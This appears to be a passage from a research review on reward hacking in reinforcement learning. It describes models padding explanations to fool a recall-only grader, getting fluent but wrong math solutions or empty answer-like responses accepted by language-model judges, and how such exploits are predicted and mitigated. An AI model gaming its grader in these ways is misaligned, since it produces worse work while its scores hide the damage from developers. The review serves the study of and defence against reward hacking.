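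A better reason to worry about optimistic graders is that their scores hide the damage. The grader that missed padding gave near-perfect scores as quality fell, whereas the grader that misread at random gave scores about 0.16 below the true quality. A developer who saw only these scores would have stopped the run with the random misreadings sooner.

### What did not replicate

The researchers repeated the experiment with different training software and added a second model, Phi-3.5-mini. Training on the padding-blind grader gave worse explanations than exact training in all ten comparisons, and the difference exceeded two standard errors in seven. But the differences were only 0.017 to 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original runs. Numerical precision, the number of trainable parameters and the amount of training did not explain why they were smaller. The values of β also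 changed. β was still higher for optimistic graders, but the ratio between the two values could be anywhere from 1 to 10.5.

A better-prepared version of Phi lost 0.087, while a weaker version lost 0.017. A model may therefore need some skill at a task before it can exploit the grader, which would make small models a poor guide to the risk in larger ones.

The team also adapted 14 real access policies, but training on them was uninformative. They were so easy that even the exact score gave no signal in 85 of 150 steps. When the team tested its existing models on five of the policies, the model that had learned to pad got the highest overall score, 0.779, against 0.728 for the untrained model. Padding brings little penalty when most features are relevant, so even a sound measure can hide it if precision and recall are combined into one number.

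### When models exploit judges of mathematics

Studies that used language models to judge mathematics found more harm. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small Qwen models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school word problems. The judge received the problem and the solution but not the correct answer. It was asked whether the answer was right, and the reward it gave depended on how strongly it favoured "yes". Claude Opus 5.5 ran the computations and wrote the manuscript under Wang's direction.

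Wang measured how often each judge scored a correct solution above an incorrect one. The selection error for such pairs is 1 minus that rate. The table shows five of the judges used to train the 0.5-billion-parameter model, which solved 33% of the test problems at the start.

| Judge | Selection error at the start | Answers accepted, start → step 150 | Problems solved at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
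| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 0.115 | 47% → 58% | 33% |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 0.156 | 57% → 91% | 25% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 0.158 | 60% → 88% | 30% |
| OLMo, 7 billion | 0.171 | 59% → 94% | 21% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 0.260 | 68% → 100% | 9% |

Across 12 pairings of model and judge, average accuracy never rose by more than 4 points. Directly rewarding correct answers raised the larger model's accuracy by 5.4 points, so its lack of progress with the judges was at least partly due to the judges themselves. The smaller model made no clear gain even with that reward, but it did not collapse as it had with the weakest judges.

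Most of the wrong answers the judges accepted were fluent solutions with an ordinary mistake. In one, every step is right until the model adds 5, 8 and 28 and gets 31. The model graders that overestimated Nemotron's IMO proofs may have missed similar mistakes too.

Wang also investigated whether exploitation depends on the judge's own ability or on its lead over the model it grades. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge had a larger lead over the smaller model than the 7-billion-parameter judge had over the larger one. If the lead were what mattered, the 3-billion-parameter judge should have taken at least as long to exploit. But it accepted half of the wrong answers it would originally have rejected after only about 26 steps, compared with about 90 for the 7-billion-parameter judge. Better judges also ended up accepting fewer wrong answers (a rank correlation of −0.69).

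With 12 pairings, however, the two explanations are hard to separate. Kenton and colleagues (2026), whom Wang cites, found that the problem gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model. Wang's experiments leave this largely untested, because only one of his judges was smaller than the model it graded, and that judge solved the problems about as well as the model did.

### Predicting which weakness a model will exploit

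Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied a cruder weakness. Their judges had the correct answer for comparison, yet some of them accepted responses that contained no mathematics and merely looked like an answer or claimed to be correct. The researchers tested 14 kinds of empty response and calculated an "exposure" for each:

exposure = responses per training step × share of responses of this kind × share of these that the judge accepts

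Each training step used 256 responses. Suppose the model writes one kind of response 4% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of these. Its exposure, the expected number of accepted responses per step, is about 6.1. If the model writes another kind 0.3% of the time and the judge accepts 90% of these, the exposure is about 0.7. The model should learn the first kind sooner because more examples of it are rewarded.

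In all 12 main runs with exploitation, the model first exploited the kind with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified that kind in only six of those runs. Lyu and colleagues also recorded predictions before ten further runs, and nine were right.

The exploitation was partly artificial, because the researchers had planted the empty responses in the model's earlier training data. The original model produced only 19 of them in 174,760 responses, and three control runs without planted examples showed no exploitation in 300 steps. The method also covers only weaknesses a developer already knows to look for.

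Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. When most honest attempts fail, an empty response that the grader accepts may be the only one in its group to earn a reward, so GRPO gives it a large advantage. This is a concern for proof training, which often uses problems that the model usually fails.

Wang was less successful at predicting how far unfamiliar judges would deteriorate. A predictor chosen from earlier runs ordered two of three pairs of new judges correctly. Ranking the judges by their initial ability to tell right solutions from wrong ones ordered all three pairs correctly, but random guessing would do so one time in six.

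### Why the findings on judges differ

Claude Haiku's task was much easier than that of Wang's judges. Haiku only identified which features an explanation cited, and a program then compared them with the minimal reasons, while Wang's judges had to decide themselves whether a solution was right. Ma and colleagues similarly found that judges graded proofs much better with a marking scheme. The harmless run supports using a judge to match text against a reliable reference, but provides little evidence about judges that work without one.

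In the study by Lyu and colleagues, the model exploited some judges even though they had a reference answer. High accuracy did not guarantee protection either. Of two related judges, the model exploited the more accurate one in all three runs on hard problems and the less accurate one in only one run. Accuracy on ordinary solutions is a poor guide to how a judge handles responses that contain no solution. It was a better guide in Wang's experiment because the exploited mistakes occurred in ordinary solutions. A developer therefore has to test a judge on both kinds of text.

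### Remedies

In the original runs by Arunkumar and colleagues, every grader with a selection error of 0.09 or less improved the model, and every grader with one above 0.19 made it worse. A developer can audit a grader by measuring its selection error, without training anything. But an audit only reveals weaknesses that its examples expose, and one without padded explanations could have missed the defect that the model exploited. After finding such a defect, the developer can correct the reward, in this case by adding a penalty for irrelevant features.

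**Limiting drift.** In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) compared the usual drift penalty with gradient regularization, which penalizes large gradients instead of restricting drift. This steers training towards regions where small changes to the model barely affect its reward. The idea is that exploits often depend on particular text, such as unusual formatting, so their rewards disappear when the model changes slightly.

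Both methods helped on school word problems when a small judge with access to the correct answer scored the solutions. The table shows accuracy after training.

| Training | 0.5-billion-parameter model | 1.5-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| Judge, no safeguard | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| Judge, drift penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Judge, gradient regularization | 41.0% | 67.8% |
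| Fixed rule for checking answers, no safeguard | 52.1% | 72.9% |

Even with the better safeguard, the judge was a worse source of rewards than the fixed rule. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that gradient regularization can also fail if a judge consistently overrates a broad class of wrong answers. In a simple simulation in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026), accepted errors became more frequent despite gradient regularization.

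**Using several judges.** None of these experiments trained a model against several judges at once. Wang gave a Llama judge some of the wrong answers that had fooled Qwen judges. Answers that had fooled the weakest Qwen judge hardly worked on the Llama judge, while those that had fooled the two stronger ones partly worked. A second judge could therefore catch many errors, but these models had not trained against the Llama judge, and a model trained against both judges might learn errors that both miss. Moya and colleagues cite Eisenstein and colleagues (2024), who found that combining several reward models reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it.

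Moya and colleagues prove that a developer cannot, in general, detect errors the grader has accepted from the training record alone. Suppose every accepted answer is correct in one case, while half are wrong in another. If the grader gives the same scores in both cases, the training logs will look the same, and more data from that grader won't distinguish them. The developer needs information from another source, such as fresh checks of the accepted answers.

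They tested this on a task in which a model replaces a string of digits according to rules. The grader checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with the right ending but a wrong beginning. After ordinary GRPO, the grader accepted 99.4% of the answers, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers then checked accepted answers for full correctness and used the results to make the known errors less likely, adjusting the update so that it did not reduce overall acceptance. Checking every accepted answer raised the share of correct answers to 97.2%, and checking a quarter of them raised it to 95.2%.

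These checks used true labels, which human graders cannot always provide. They would also be expensive for proofs. QED-Nano generated 1,024 proofs per training step. If its judge accepted 400 of them, checking a quarter of those would take 100 expert gradings at every step. The experiment does not show whether checking a much smaller share would be enough.

### What carries over to proofs and tutoring

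All the trained models in these studies had about 4 billion parameters or fewer, and their tasks were far simpler than writing an Olympiad proof or teaching a student. The effect sizes are therefore unlikely to carry over to larger models and harder tasks, especially since the exact-score experiment did not reproduce its own effect size.

The padding result does point to a risk for marking schemes, because a scheme that awards points for each expected step and deducts none for false statements works like the recall-only grader. QED-Nano's schemes include deductions and caps to prevent this. Developers could audit how well a judge applies them by having it grade pairs of proofs of the same problem in which one is clearly better, including proofs with planted errors or irrelevant material. This audit would be less exact than one for access policies, because experts sometimes disagree about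 how many points a proof deserves.

Tutoring is harder to audit. A developer can write one dialogue that leaks the answer and another that doesn't, then check which one the judge rates higher. But to test the judge on two dialogues that don't leak it, the developer would need to know which one taught a student more. Northcutt and colleagues could not reliably distinguish even whole AI tutors by learning gains, and distinguishing individual dialogues would be harder still.
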